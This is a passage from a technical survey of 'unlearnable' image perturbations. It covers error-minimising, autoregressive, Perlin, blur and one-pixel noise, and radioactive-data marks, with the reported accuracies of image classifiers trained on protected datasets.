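Zhu and colleagues found that networks trained on perturbed images had learned a general rule that works only when the noise is present. A network that had simply memorised its training images would fail on every new image, with or without noise. These networks scored at least 99.98% on perturbed validation images, compared with 10% to 15% on clean ones, in tests of five kinds of noise that included sample-wise error-minimising noise and NTGA. Accuracy on the perturbed images stayed above 90% even after the researchers raised or lowered every pixel value by half the brightness range, which ruins most of the picture but preserves the differences within the noise.

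Liu and colleagues moved sample-wise noise from one picture to another and counted how often a trained ResNet-18 gave the label that belonged to the noise. It did so on 88% of test images with NTGA noise and on 96% with noise from PIL, Liu and colleagues' own method. Huang and colleagues had done something similar with class-wise patterns.

The exception was robust error-minimising noise, a later version of error-minimising noise whose surrogate is trained adversarially. The network classified only 18% of images according to this noise, although its accuracy on the clean training images was only 20%. The noise may work only in combination with the image it was made for. If so, it does not act as a simple label that can be detached from the image.

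### Noise that works without being linearly separable

Yu and colleagues suggested that every effective perturbation might be linearly separable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found a counterexample in autoregressive noise, where a formula computes each value from its neighbours. They also fitted linear classifiers to the perturbed images, because a trainer's model never receives the noise on its own. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10. The autoregressive noise has an L2 limit of 1, and the others have an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

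| Perturbation | Linear fit to the noise alone | Linear fit to the perturbed images | Clean accuracy of ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.94% | 94.37% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 100% | 100% | 24.56% |
| Robust error-minimising | 100% | 77.21% | 26.86% |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 100% | 62.40% | 7.96% |
| NTGA | 100% | 31.48% | 40.78% |
| Autoregressive | 39.58% | 53.97% | 13.77% |
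| Random signs, class-wise | 100% | 100% | 10.03% |

The autoregressive noise is among the most damaging, even though a linear classifier fits it less well than it fits clean pictures. Linear separability is therefore often enough to make noise effective, but it is not necessary. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that a small two-layer convolutional network can still separate this noise. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the whole image, so they can easily detect a fixed relation between neighbouring pixels, while a linear classifier needs a fixed value at a fixed position. The noise's effectiveness seems to depend on whether it is simple for the type of network that trains on it.

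The middle column weakens the original evidence further. Targeted error-maximising noise is perfectly separable by itself, but images that contain it are only slightly easier to sort than clean ones, and images with NTGA noise are harder. A deep network trained on these images must use something more complicated than a weighted sum of pixels. The shortcut account still holds if "shortcut" means a feature that is easy for the network to learn, but this version is harder to test because it includes no independent measure of what is easy.

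### Content first, then noise

Networks appear to learn content and noise together at first, and to depend on the noise only later. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, tracked a ResNet-18 as it trained on CIFAR-10 images with robust error-minimising noise. For about three epochs, accuracy rose on both the perturbed training images and the clean test images. Training accuracy then climbed steeply while test accuracy fell. Two larger networks showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

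Dang and colleagues also found that the gradient in an early layer soon became very small. Small gradients explain why the network stops learning content once the noise predicts the labels, but not why its test accuracy falls. The fall suggests that training also overwrites some of what the network had already learned.

Liu and colleagues measured the change differently. At each epoch, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters for a batch of perturbed images and for the clean originals, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two gradients. The similarity is 1 if both gradients would move the parameters in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated.

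| Epoch | Error-minimising | Robust error-minimising | Error-maximising, targeted | NTGA | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 1 | −0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.23 | −0.19 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.08 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

With most kinds of noise, the network's updates in the first epochs would also suit training on clean images, but by epoch 10 they are unrelated to it. For robust error-minimising noise, this change comes at epoch 3, the same epoch at which Dang and colleagues saw test accuracy change direction. With ordinary error-minimising noise, there is hardly any early period of useful updates, which is consistent with the low clean accuracy that Huang and colleagues saw throughout training. The values fluctuate between epochs, so the overall trend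 is more reliable than any single value.

Dang and colleagues then tested which part of the network is responsible. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean images and copied either its first two or its last two blocks of layers into an untrained network. They kept the copied blocks fixed and trained the rest on perturbed images. The network with clean early layers did better on clean test images than the one with clean late layers, presumably because the clean late layers received signals from early layers that had learned to respond to the noise. The early layers of an image network mostly detect edges, colours and fine textures, so it makes sense that faint pixel patterns would affect them most. Dang and colleagues used this result to design a countermeasure that slows learning in the early layers.

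Methods for reducing ordinary overfitting did not have this effect. In the same study, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, left clean accuracy at 25%. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, left it at 22% to 24%. Neither method pushes the network to learn the content, since the noise predicts the labels of all the training images.

### What the networks still know

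A network that scores poorly on clean images may still have learned something about their content. The last layer of a classifier turns the features computed by the earlier layers into a score for each class. If the network has learned both noise and content, the last layer may give the noise too much weight. To test this, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 after every epoch of training on perturbed CIFAR-10 images, kept its earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images.

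With targeted error-maximising noise, the best saved version reached a clean accuracy of 69.99%, compared with 7.96% for the network as originally trained. For the other noise types, the best results were 66.79% with random class-wise signs, 58.73% with autoregressive noise and 57.12% with NTGA. A new last layer on an untrained network, whose features are random, reached 35.97%. Little could be recovered with error-minimising noise, which gave 39.56% in its sample-wise form and 34.09% in its class-wise form, the latter slightly worse than random features.

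Models learned their best features at different points in training, depending on what the noise contained. With error-maximising noise, the features kept improving even as clean accuracy dropped below chance. Models trained on this noise learn real features under the wrong labels, so a new last layer only has to correct the labels. Random signs and autoregressive noise contain nothing useful, so the best features came from the early epochs, before the model relied mainly on the noise.

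The results also varied with the architecture. Autoregressive noise left a VGG-16 with features barely better than random ones and left a GoogLeNet with worse features. A vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, learned useful features from all eleven perturbed datasets and beat an untrained one by 7 to 32 points.

These percentages are a poor measure of what a trainer would gain, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the best epoch for each dataset and gave every network 5,000 clean images. A ResNet-18 trained on that many clean images alone reached about 69% in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 83% in Yu and colleagues'. A trainer who has the clean images might do as well without the protected ones. The finding matters more for a protector who cares about privacy, because the model can contain information about protected images even when its predictions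 look random.

### Noise from a linear surrogate

If simple noise is enough, the protector may not need a deep surrogate. Liu and colleagues' method, Perturbation-Induced Linearization or PIL, uses only a linear classifier f, which for CIFAR-10 has 30,720 weights. They train f on the clean images, freeze it and compute a pattern u for each image x with label y by minimising

λ · CE(f(u), y) + (1 − λ) · KL(f(x − u), uniform)

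CE is the cross-entropy loss, −log p for the correct label, so the first term is small when f can tell the label from the pattern alone. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The second term is small when f gives every class the same probability once the pattern is subtracted from the picture, so the resulting picture contains no information that a linear model can use. The program adjusts u in 30 small steps, trimming it to the 8/255 limit after each, and releases x − u, so the perturbation δ is −u.

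Both terms push u towards the features f uses as evidence for the correct class. Subtracting a little of this evidence cancels what the picture already contains, while subtracting more leaves a strong signal of the opposite sign, which the trainer's model learns to associate with the label. Because the subtraction lowers the surrogate's score for the correct class, PIL closely resembles error-maximising noise computed on a linear surrogate.

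Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.9, which gives most of the weight to the first term, the one that adds a shortcut. With that term alone (λ = 1), a ResNet-18 trained with flips and crops had a clean accuracy of 13.12%. With only the second term (λ = 0), which hides the content from a linear model, it reached 90.71%. Adding a shortcut therefore causes nearly all of the loss in accuracy, which directly supports the shortcut explanation.

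PIL perturbed CIFAR-10 in 41 seconds, compared with about 27 minutes for error-minimising noise and 11 hours for targeted error-maximising noise. In the main tests, it lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 92.11% to 12.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.00% to 2.26% on 100 ImageNet classes. Of the five architectures tested on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 had the highest clean accuracy, at 20.32%.

### Do deep networks become more linear?

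Liu and colleagues propose that perturbations work by making deep networks behave like linear ones, which cannot represent complex content. They measured linearity indirectly, using the fast gradient sign method, an attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. The attack shifts every pixel value of a test image by one fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. It works best where the loss changes in a nearly straight line, so Liu and colleagues treated a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of a more linear network.

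Networks trained on half clean and half perturbed images were compared with networks trained on the clean half alone. A step of one brightness level lowered accuracy from 89.73% to 45.33% when the perturbed half contained PIL noise, and from 87.69% to 59.69% when networks were trained on the clean half alone, so the drop was 16.4 points larger with PIL noise. For seven other methods, the extra drop ranged from 9.6 to 25.4 points. When only a tenth of the images contained PIL noise, the extra drop was 1.4 points.

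The results show that training on perturbed data makes a network more vulnerable to small changes, but linearity is only one possible reason. A network that has learned to respond to patterns of eight brightness levels should be easy to mislead with a faint pattern, whether or not its response is linear. Autoregressive noise, which is not linearly separable, caused one of the largest extra losses, at 25.2 points. Liu and colleagues found that networks trained on PIL data respond more strongly to input changes in almost every direction, but this does not establish that their response is linear.

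Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, raise a more basic difficulty with the idea that the noise merely turns a deep network into a linear one. Linear classifiers trained on protected CIFAR-10 images still reach a clean accuracy above 30%, not far below the roughly 40% that Liu and colleagues report for a linear classifier trained on clean images. Deep networks can fall to 10%. If the idea were right, they should do about as well as linear classifiers, so some of the damage must have another cause.

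Zhu and colleagues estimated the mutual information between a network's features for clean images and for perturbed ones, which measures how much one set of features reveals about the other. On a ResNet-18, the estimate was 0.67 for random noise, 0.64 for error-minimising noise and 0.59 for error-maximising noise. Across the methods, larger reductions in mutual information tended to go with larger losses of accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Both the reductions and the losses were larger in deeper networks. Each layer of a deep network can amplify a small difference, whereas a linear classifier works directly on the pixels, which the noise can barely change.

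Zhu and colleagues then designed noise to reduce mutual information by making the features of images in the same class as similar as possible. This noise lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 to 9.95%. This is a strong result, but noise that gives all images of a class similar features is also an obvious shortcut. A network that relies on any shortcut will compute different features when the shortcut is missing, so lower mutual information could just as easily be a consequence of shortcut learning as a separate cause of the damage. The contribution of depth is harder to dispute, and it explains why noise that a linear model can detect harms a deep network much more than a linear one.

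## Noise made by formula: Perlin noise and other patterns

Liu and colleagues needed only a linear surrogate, but they still had to train it on the pictures they wanted to protect. A formula requires no training. The protector chooses a few numbers, computes a pattern from them and adds it to the pictures, usually within seconds and without a graphics processor or anyone else's photographs. Perlin noise is the best-known formula of this kind, but its value as protection is less certain than that of several lesser-known patterns, which researchers have tested directly.

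### How to compute Perlin noise

Graphics programmers use Perlin noise to draw clouds, fire and stone. Ordinary random noise gives every pixel its own independent value. Perlin noise makes random choices only at widely spaced grid points and fills in the space between them smoothly, so neighbouring pixels get similar values. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, set out the usual procedure:

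1. Lay a grid over the picture, with lines λ pixels apart.
2. Place an arrow of length one at every grid point, pointing in a random direction. A shuffled table picks the directions, so the same table always produces the same pattern.
3. For each pixel, find the four corners of its grid cell. At each corner, take the dot product of the arrow and the offset from the corner to the pixel: multiply the two horizontal parts, multiply the two vertical parts and add the results.
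4. Blend the four dot products into a single value, giving nearer corners more weight. The weights come from the curve s(t) = 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³, where t runs from 0 at one side of the cell to 1 at the other.

The curve is flat at both ends, so the pattern has no visible creases where two cells meet.

Take a CIFAR-10 picture with grid lines 8 pixels apart, and the pixel in column 10 and row 4, counting from zero. It lies a quarter of the way across its cell and halfway down. Suppose the table has placed these four arrows, with the vertical direction measured downwards:

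| Corner | Arrow | Offset to the pixel | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (−1, 0) | (0.25, 0.5) | −0.25 |
| Top right | (0, 1) | (−0.75, 0.5) | 0.50 |
| Bottom left | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.25, −0.5) | 0.55 |
| Bottom right | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.75, −0.5) | −0.90 |

The horizontal weight is s(0.25), or about 0.104. Blending the top two corners gives −0.25 + 0.104 × 0.75 = −0.17, and blending the bottom two gives 0.55 − 0.104 × 1.45 = 0.40. The vertical weight is s(0.5) = 0.5, so the pixel's noise value p is the average of these results, about 0.11.

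A single grid produces soft blobs of roughly one size. To add finer detail, programmers compute the noise again on grids with a half, a quarter and an eighth of the spacing, and add up the layers, which they call octaves. Co and colleagues then pass the sum through a sine function, which turns the blobs into bands like the contour lines on a map. With Ω octaves and grid spacings λx and λy, their pattern is

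S(x, y) = sum over n = 1 to Ω of p(2ⁿ⁻¹x/λx, 2ⁿ⁻¹y/λy)

G(x, y) = sin(2πφ · S(x, y))

A larger φ makes the bands thinner and more numerous. The whole pattern depends on four numbers (λx, λy, Ω and φ) and the shuffled table.

G always lies between −1 and 1, so the protector can stay within the budget by setting δ = ε · G. For the pixel in the example, with one octave and φ = 1, G is about 0.66, so with a budget of 8/255 the pixel rises by 5 brightness levels. With φ = 4, it would rise by only 2. The protector can also multiply G by more than ε and clip the result to the range −ε to ε. Most values then sit at one of the two limits, which uses more of the budget but gives the bands harder edges. A final clip keeps every pixel in the released picture between black and white.

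### Giving each class its own pattern

Noise can only act as a shortcut if it predicts the label. The simplest way to achieve this is to give each class its own seed, the number a program uses to shuffle the table. All pictures of cats then get one pattern and all pictures of ships another. This is called class-wise noise. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) point out its weakness in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, which is that averaging all the pictures in a class reveals the pattern. If pixel values vary by about 64 levels from picture to picture, an average over 5,000 pictures varies by only about one level, and a pattern of eight levels stands out. A smooth pattern might be somewhat harder to tell apart from the average cat picture, which is itself a smooth blur.

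Alternatively, the protector can give each class its own grid spacing or band frequency and use a fresh seed for every picture. Cats might get wide bands and ships narrow ones, with the bands in different places each time. The patterns then average out to roughly zero, so averaging the pictures reveals little. A linear classifier would also find little to use, but a convolutional network should still recognise the texture, as it does with autoregressive noise.

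Both schemes require everyone who contributes to a class to use the same settings. A platform can arrange this for its users, but separate owners of cat photographs probably cannot. Coordination is easier for portraits if the trainer's classes are people's names. The photographs of the woman from the first example would then form their own class, and she could choose a seed without consulting anyone.

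### Evidence on Perlin noise

Co and colleagues tested Perlin noise on image classifiers that were already trained, adding 1,000 Perlin patterns to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The patterns could change each value by up to 16 brightness levels, twice the usual limit. Inception v3, an image network from Google, misclassified 57.7% of the photographs with the median pattern. With random noise that moved every value by the full 16 levels, it misclassified 27.0%, only a little above its ordinary error rate of 22.3%. Patterns that worked on one network usually worked on others too. The table shows the error rates for a single pattern.

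| Network | Error without noise | Error with one Perlin pattern |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% |

These networks had not been trained on Perlin noise, and it disrupted them far more than random noise of the same size. Co and colleagues think this is because Perlin noise resembles the simple features, such as edges and stripes, that the early layers of an image network detect. If so, a new network should quickly learn to detect Perlin noise, but that does not mean it would link a pattern to a class. About 80% of the Perlin patterns pushed no more than a tenth of the photographs towards any one wrong label, so the trained networks mostly did not associate a pattern with a particular class. For Perlin noise to protect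 data, a network would have to learn that association during training.

Inoue, Yamagata and Kataoka (2021), in *Initialization Using Perlin Noise for Training Networks*, trained networks to make such links. They generated Perlin noise images on grids of different fineness and labelled each image by its grid's fineness in each direction, which gave up to 1,296 categories. Images in the same category shared only their grid, as in the frequency scheme above. A network learned to sort these images and then trained on photographs as usual.

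The study shows that the networks learned something from the sorting, although it does not report how accurately they sorted. The first layer acquired filters for edges and textures, and accuracy on photographs later improved. A ResNet-50 that began with Perlin noise reached 77.42% on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.16% for the best conventional starting point. On a dataset of textures such as "striped" and "marbled", it reached 55.03% instead of 27.51%. Adding categories helped more than adding images per category, which suggests that the networks could detect fine differences between patterns.

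Inoue and colleagues trained the networks on pure noise at full strength, whereas a protector adds noise that is much fainter than the photograph. The improvement on photographs also shows that training on Perlin noise does no harm in itself. Any harm from a protector's noise would have to come from it replacing the photograph's content as the easiest way to predict the label.

In *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks* (Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars, 2026), the model could learn from both Perlin noise and real image content. The study used MRI slices of brains with and without tumours. Nikulins and colleagues distorted some of the tumour-free scans with Perlin noise, relabelled them as tumours and made them 10% of the data. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on this data classified 97% of test images correctly, but labelled 96% of the distorted tumour-free scans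 as tumours. It had learned to treat both real tumours and the Perlin distortion as signs of the tumour class.

This is a backdoor, and it differs from the protector's case in almost every respect. The noise supplies a map that moves pixels horizontally and vertically, with an amplitude of 10 positions, rather than changing their brightness directly. A pixel near the edge of the skull can therefore change from black to almost white, a change far beyond any small L-infinity budget. Nikulins and colleagues describe the distortion as hidden from people, but also as more visible than their other digital trigger, which raised the black background by one brightness level. The false labels forced the network to use the distortion, since nothing else in those scans pointed to a tumour. With correct labels, a protector can only offer the noise as an easier alternative to the content. The model also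 still worked on ordinary scans, so the trigger would not deter a trainer who wanted a tumour classifier.

No published experiment seems to have added bounded Perlin noise to correctly labelled training pictures and then measured clean accuracy, so the case for Perlin noise as protection is indirect.

(Perlin noise also has competitors within computer graphics. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, object that it is slow to compute and leaves visible traces of the grid's directions. They propose Simplex noise, which replaces the square cells with triangles, and Worley noise, which scatters points over the picture and colours each pixel according to its distance from the nearest one. Both fooled finished classifiers more often than earlier procedural noise did, but these were again attacks on finished models.)

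### Patches of uniform noise

Of the patterns tested, the patches that Yu and colleagues used to test linear separability are perhaps the most similar to Perlin noise, because they are also random on a coarse grid and uniform or smooth at small distances. For CIFAR-10, a program draws a 5-by-5 grid of numbers for each picture. Each class has its own list of 25 high and low settings, and the numbers for each picture scatter around the settings of its class. The program enlarges every number into a square of 8 by 8 pixels, crops the pattern to the size of the picture and scales down its values. Each picture gets slightly different noise, but a weighted sum can still separate the classes.

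Yu and colleagues fixed the L2 norm of the noise at 6/255 times the square root of the number of values, which is about 1.3 for CIFAR-10. This corresponds to a typical change of six brightness levels per value, so the noise is about as strong overall as noise under the usual budget, which limits each change to eight levels. However, the L2 norm does not limit individual changes, and if they are roughly normally distributed, almost a fifth of them exceed eight levels.

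The program took less than three seconds on one processor core, compared with about an hour on a graphics processor for error-minimising noise. The patches limited a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.54% on CIFAR-10, 8.0% on SVHN, 9.0% on CIFAR-100 and 11.0% on 100 ImageNet classes. The older VGG-11 was the most resistant network on CIFAR-10, with 28.3% accuracy.

Yu and colleagues also repeated Huang and colleagues' WebFace test. The classifier recognised the 50 people protected with patches 13.6% of the time, compared with 16% for error-minimising noise. The patches required no photographs of other people.

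### Noise that each pixel inherits from its neighbours

Autoregressive noise, the counterexample to linear separability in the previous section, looks more complicated but follows a simple rule. Each value is a weighted sum of the values before it. In a one-dimensional example, each value is half the previous value plus half the one before that, so a sequence starting with 4 and −2 continues 1, −0.5, 0.25. A filter with the weights 0.5, 0.5 and −1 gives zero everywhere on this sequence, because it subtracts each value from the weighted sum that produced it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call this an AR filter. It generally gives a nonzero result on noise made with other weights. Convolutional networks are built from filters of this kind.

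For pictures, the rule works in a window of 3 by 3 pixels. The program fills the first two rows and columns with random values, then slides the window from left to right and top to bottom, computing each new value from the eight others in the window. Each class has three sets of eight weights, one for each colour. The program then cuts off the random border and scales the noise to the chosen L2 norm. The random start differs for each picture, so no two pictures get the same noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the parameters of a three-layer convolutional network by hand, and it correctly sorted all 5,000 noise samples from each of ten processes.

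Finding suitable weights is the slow part. Most random choices either produce values that grow without limit or resemble a choice already made, so the program keeps drawing until it has enough different ones. For ten classes this took 11 hours on a single processor, but the protector has to do it only once because the weights do not depend on the pictures. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used one collection for three datasets. Throughout the table, the typical change is about 4.6 brightness levels per value. STL-10 needs a larger L2 norm for the same typical change because its pictures are larger, at 96 by 96 pixels.

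| Dataset | L2 norm | ResNet-18 without noise | ResNet-18 with autoregressive noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 1 | 96.40% | 6.77% |
| STL-10 | 3 | 83.65% | 11.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.62% | 11.75% |
| CIFAR-100 (own set of weights) | 1 | 75.30% | 4.24% |

The noise was effective on every architecture in the study. The highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 19.66%, for a vision transformer. It is a little surprising that the noise worked on a transformer, because it exploits the way small filters slide over the picture, and a transformer does not use such filters.

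These results rely on an L2 limit, which allows a few values to change a lot. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues shrank the noise until no value changed by more than 8 levels, a ResNet-18 reached 20.49% accuracy. They had to shrink the whole pattern because clipping only the largest values would have broken the rule that links each pixel to its neighbours. Autoregressive noise therefore works under the usual 8-level limit, but less well.

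### A different blur for each class

The other two methods do not keep their changes within the usual budget. *CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) blurs the pictures of each class with a different filter. For CIFAR-10 the filter is a 3 by 3 grid of weights. One weight, at a random position, is 1, and the other eight are random numbers between 0 and 0.3. Each new pixel is the weighted sum of the old pixels under the filter. *CUDA* then divides the new picture by its highest value to keep it within the normal brightness range. Since the eight small weights add up to 1.2 on average, more than half of each pixel's new value typically comes from the pixels with those weights.

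The protector blurs the picture instead of adding a pattern to it, so the effect depends on the content. It is strongest along edges, while plain areas change only in brightness. The filters come from a secret seed, and Sadasivan and colleagues assume that the protector deletes the originals. Otherwise a trainer who obtained some of them could work out the filters.

Blurring CIFAR-10 took 10.8 seconds and reduced the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 94.66% to 18.48%. On 100 ImageNet classes, a larger and gentler filter reduced it from 80.66% to 8.96%. To test how much of the loss came from lower picture quality, Sadasivan and colleagues also applied a single blur to all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy fell only to 90.47%, so picture quality accounts for about four points of the loss, and nearly all the rest is due to the link between blur and label.

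Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, repeated the experiment and obtained 23.25% on CIFAR-10 and 2.68% on the ImageNet classes. They also found that sharpening and filtering the pictures undoes much of the protection on CIFAR-10.

### A single pixel

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) changes one pixel in each picture, using the same position and colour for every picture in a class. To choose the position and colour, a program tries every position with each of the eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each either fully off or fully on. For CIFAR-10 this makes 8,192 combinations per class. The program scores each combination by the average difference between the new colour and the original pixel, divided by the variance of that difference across the class. The winning pixel stands out strongly and about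 equally in every picture. For example, a white dot in a corner that is nearly always dark would score well.

The search takes about 30 seconds. The resulting pixel changes lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 94.01% to 15.56% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.18% to 9.68% on 100 ImageNet classes. Like Evtimov and colleagues' bright dots, the changed pixel hardly affects the photograph, but the change can be more than twenty times the usual limit.

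Changing a single pixel works against adversarial training but is less effective when the training pictures are randomly altered. Adversarial training with a limit of eight levels does not help the trainer (accuracy is 11.08%), because it only teaches a network to ignore small changes. But Cutout, a common technique that blanks out a random square of each training picture, often removes the pixel and raises accuracy to 61.68%. RandAugment, which applies random changes of colour and shape, raises it to 71.18%. Spreading the shortcut over four pixels makes it harder to remove, and accuracy is then 20.15% under Cutout and 33.51% under RandAugment, though four bright dots are also easier to see.

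### How large the changes are

Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured several of these perturbations on the same dataset by subtracting the original pictures from the released ones. The table combines their averages for CIFAR-10 with the computing times and ResNet-18 accuracies from the original studies. They did not measure the patches, so the L2 norm for those is calculated from the settings Yu and colleagues used. I have converted the L-infinity norms to brightness levels.

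| Perturbation | L2 norm | L-infinity norm | Computing time | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise, for comparison | 1.49 | 8 levels | about half an hour | 19.93% |
| Linearly separable patches | 1.30 | no fixed limit | under 3 seconds | 13.54% |
| Autoregressive noise | 0.99 | 23 levels | 11 hours, once | 11.75% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 1.07 | 173 levels | 30 seconds | 15.56% |
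| Class-wise blur (CUDA) | 6.63 | 138 levels | 11 seconds | 18.48% |

In their standard form, all four formula-based methods change some pixel values by more than the usual limit of 8 levels. Three of them have a smaller L2 norm than error-minimising noise, so they change the picture less in total but spread the change less evenly. The fourth, a blur, is visible to people and has an L2 norm almost four times the maximum of about 1.7 that the limit allows. Part of that norm probably comes from the change in brightness, which a viewer may mind less than the loss of sharpness.

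Despite these differences, networks learn to use all of these patterns as labels. Kim and Sandoval-Segura trained networks on pictures with the blur, the single pixel, autoregressive noise or a pattern of four coloured squares, and then applied the same changes to test pictures. Accuracy was between 86% and 100% when the change matched the picture's class, and below 7% when it belonged to the next class.

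### Smooth patterns compared with random ones

A protector who chooses Perlin noise has to decide how smooth to make it, and a smooth pattern probably needs a larger ε than a random one. Natural pictures vary mostly at low frequencies, with brightness changing gradually across a sky or a face. A smooth pattern resembles this variation, so a network has more trouble telling the two apart. This is an inference rather than an experimental result.

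An extreme case shows how large the effect can be. In the earlier sign-pattern calculation, every pixel value had its own random sign, so the picture's contributions mostly cancelled, leaving a typical total of 14 against the pattern's 96. Suppose instead that the signs and the picture are both constant within each square of 8 by 8 pixels. The picture's 64 contributions from a square then add up instead of cancelling, and its typical total rises eightfold to 111. At 8/255 the linear detector would mislabel about 19% of the pictures, and restoring the original advantage would take a budget of 64/255. Real pictures vary within such squares, so the true effect is smaller.

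Experiments with networks partly suggest the opposite. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared class-wise patterns of different smoothness on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and the usual random crops and flips. At an L2 norm of 0.5, the typical change is just over two brightness levels.

| Pattern | Clean accuracy at L2 norm 0.5 | Clean accuracy at L2 norm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random value for each pixel | 93.76% | 18.45% |
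| 16 uniform squares, 8 pixels wide | 47.35% | 15.75% |
| 4 uniform squares, 16 pixels wide | 57.48% | 20.75% |
| Autoregressive noise (different for each picture) | 14.28% | 11.75% |

At the smaller size, the per-pixel pattern had no effect, while both patterns of squares roughly halved the accuracy. At the larger size, the per-pixel pattern was effective on the ResNet-18, but a VGG-19 still reached 81.98% accuracy and an EfficientNet 86.89%. With 16 squares, neither network exceeded 20%.

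Crops and flips are the likely reason, as they were when Yu and colleagues had to replace per-pixel noise with patches. A square 8 pixels wide still overlaps seven-eighths of its old position after a one-pixel shift. The calculation applies its linear detector only to unshifted pictures, so it leaves out the main advantage of smooth patterns.

The table also partly supports the inference. The four large squares were less effective than the 16 smaller ones at both sizes, and the same was true on SVHN, STL-10 and CIFAR-100. Beyond a certain point, a coarser pattern seems to need more strength, although having only four squares also makes it harder to give each class a distinct pattern. Autoregressive noise is also consistent with the inference. Its weights add up to one, so the matching filter gives zero on any uniform area of the picture as well as on the noise itself. The filter therefore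 removes the gradual changes that dominate natural pictures, which may be why this noise is so effective at half the usual strength.

For Perlin noise on pictures of this size, these results suggest starting with a grid spacing of about 8 pixels, few octaves and a small φ. A much wider spacing would bring the pattern closer to the four large squares, and a high φ would produce thin bands that a crop or flip can easily misalign. Raising ε to make up for a coarse pattern would make the noise easier to see, and Co and colleagues note that smooth patterns already tend to be more visible than fine ones with the same norm.

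## Marks that reveal training without spoiling the model

A mark needs to do less than the patterns in the previous sections, because the model only has to learn it alongside a picture's content, not in place of it. The data's owner later tests a suspect model for a behaviour that training on the marked data would cause and that a model trained without that data would almost never show.

The hard part is ruling out coincidence. The data's owner needs to know the test's false-positive rate, which is the share of models not trained on the data that the test would wrongly flag. Some methods come with a proof of this rate, while for others it can only be estimated from experiments.

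### Radioactive data

Sablayrolles and colleagues call their marked pictures radioactive, after the tracers doctors use to follow a substance through the body. Their method uses the last layer of an image classifier. This layer takes the features of a picture x, a list of d numbers written φ(x), and scores each class by multiplying each number by the corresponding weight in the class's list w and adding the results.

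For each class, the owner draws a random direction u in the space of features, a vector of length one, and keeps it secret. A surrogate network then helps to shift the features of the marked pictures along u. For each picture, a program looks for the δ that minimises

−(φ(x + δ) − φ(x)) · u + λ₁‖δ‖₂ + λ₂‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂

within a fixed limit on the change to any pixel value. The first term rewards movement along u, and the other two keep the changes to the pixels and the features small. The program also crops the picture at random while it searches, so that the mark survives the trainer's own cropping. On ImageNet, the finished noise typically changes a value by about two brightness levels.

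During training, each update adds a multiple of the pictures' features to w, the weight vector of their class. If all those features contain a little of the vector u, it accumulates in w. To detect this, the owner measures the cosine similarity between u and w.

The null hypothesis is that the model never trained on marked data. In that case w is independent of u, which the owner drew at random, so the cosine between them varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The p-value is the probability that a model not trained on marked data would give a cosine at least as high as the one observed.

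A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so the standard deviation is about 0.044. Suppose the owner measures a cosine of 0.10 for one class. The p-value is about 0.012, which is too weak for an accusation. But every class has its own random direction, so the owner can combine the results with Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

Z = −2 · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … )

For a model that was not trained on the marked data, Z follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per class, so it averages 20 for ten classes. If all ten classes have a cosine of 0.10, Z is about 89 and the combined p-value is roughly one in ten billion. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much weaker alignment is enough.

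The trainer's network computes different features from the surrogate's, so the owner cannot compare w with u directly. The owner therefore runs the same clean pictures through both networks, fits a linear map between the two sets of features, and uses it to translate the weights.

Sablayrolles and colleagues made the marks with a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and tested them on other networks trained from scratch. With 1% of ImageNet marked, the p-value was about 10⁻⁷ for a ResNet-50 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for a DenseNet-121, but only 0.007 for a VGG-16. Two public networks that had never trained on marked pictures gave 0.15 and 0.51, too high to suggest that they had. The marks were weaker when the surrogate had trained on a different dataset. With an ImageNet surrogate, the owner of Places205, a collection of photographs of scenes, had to mark 10% of the pictures to get a p-value below 0.001.

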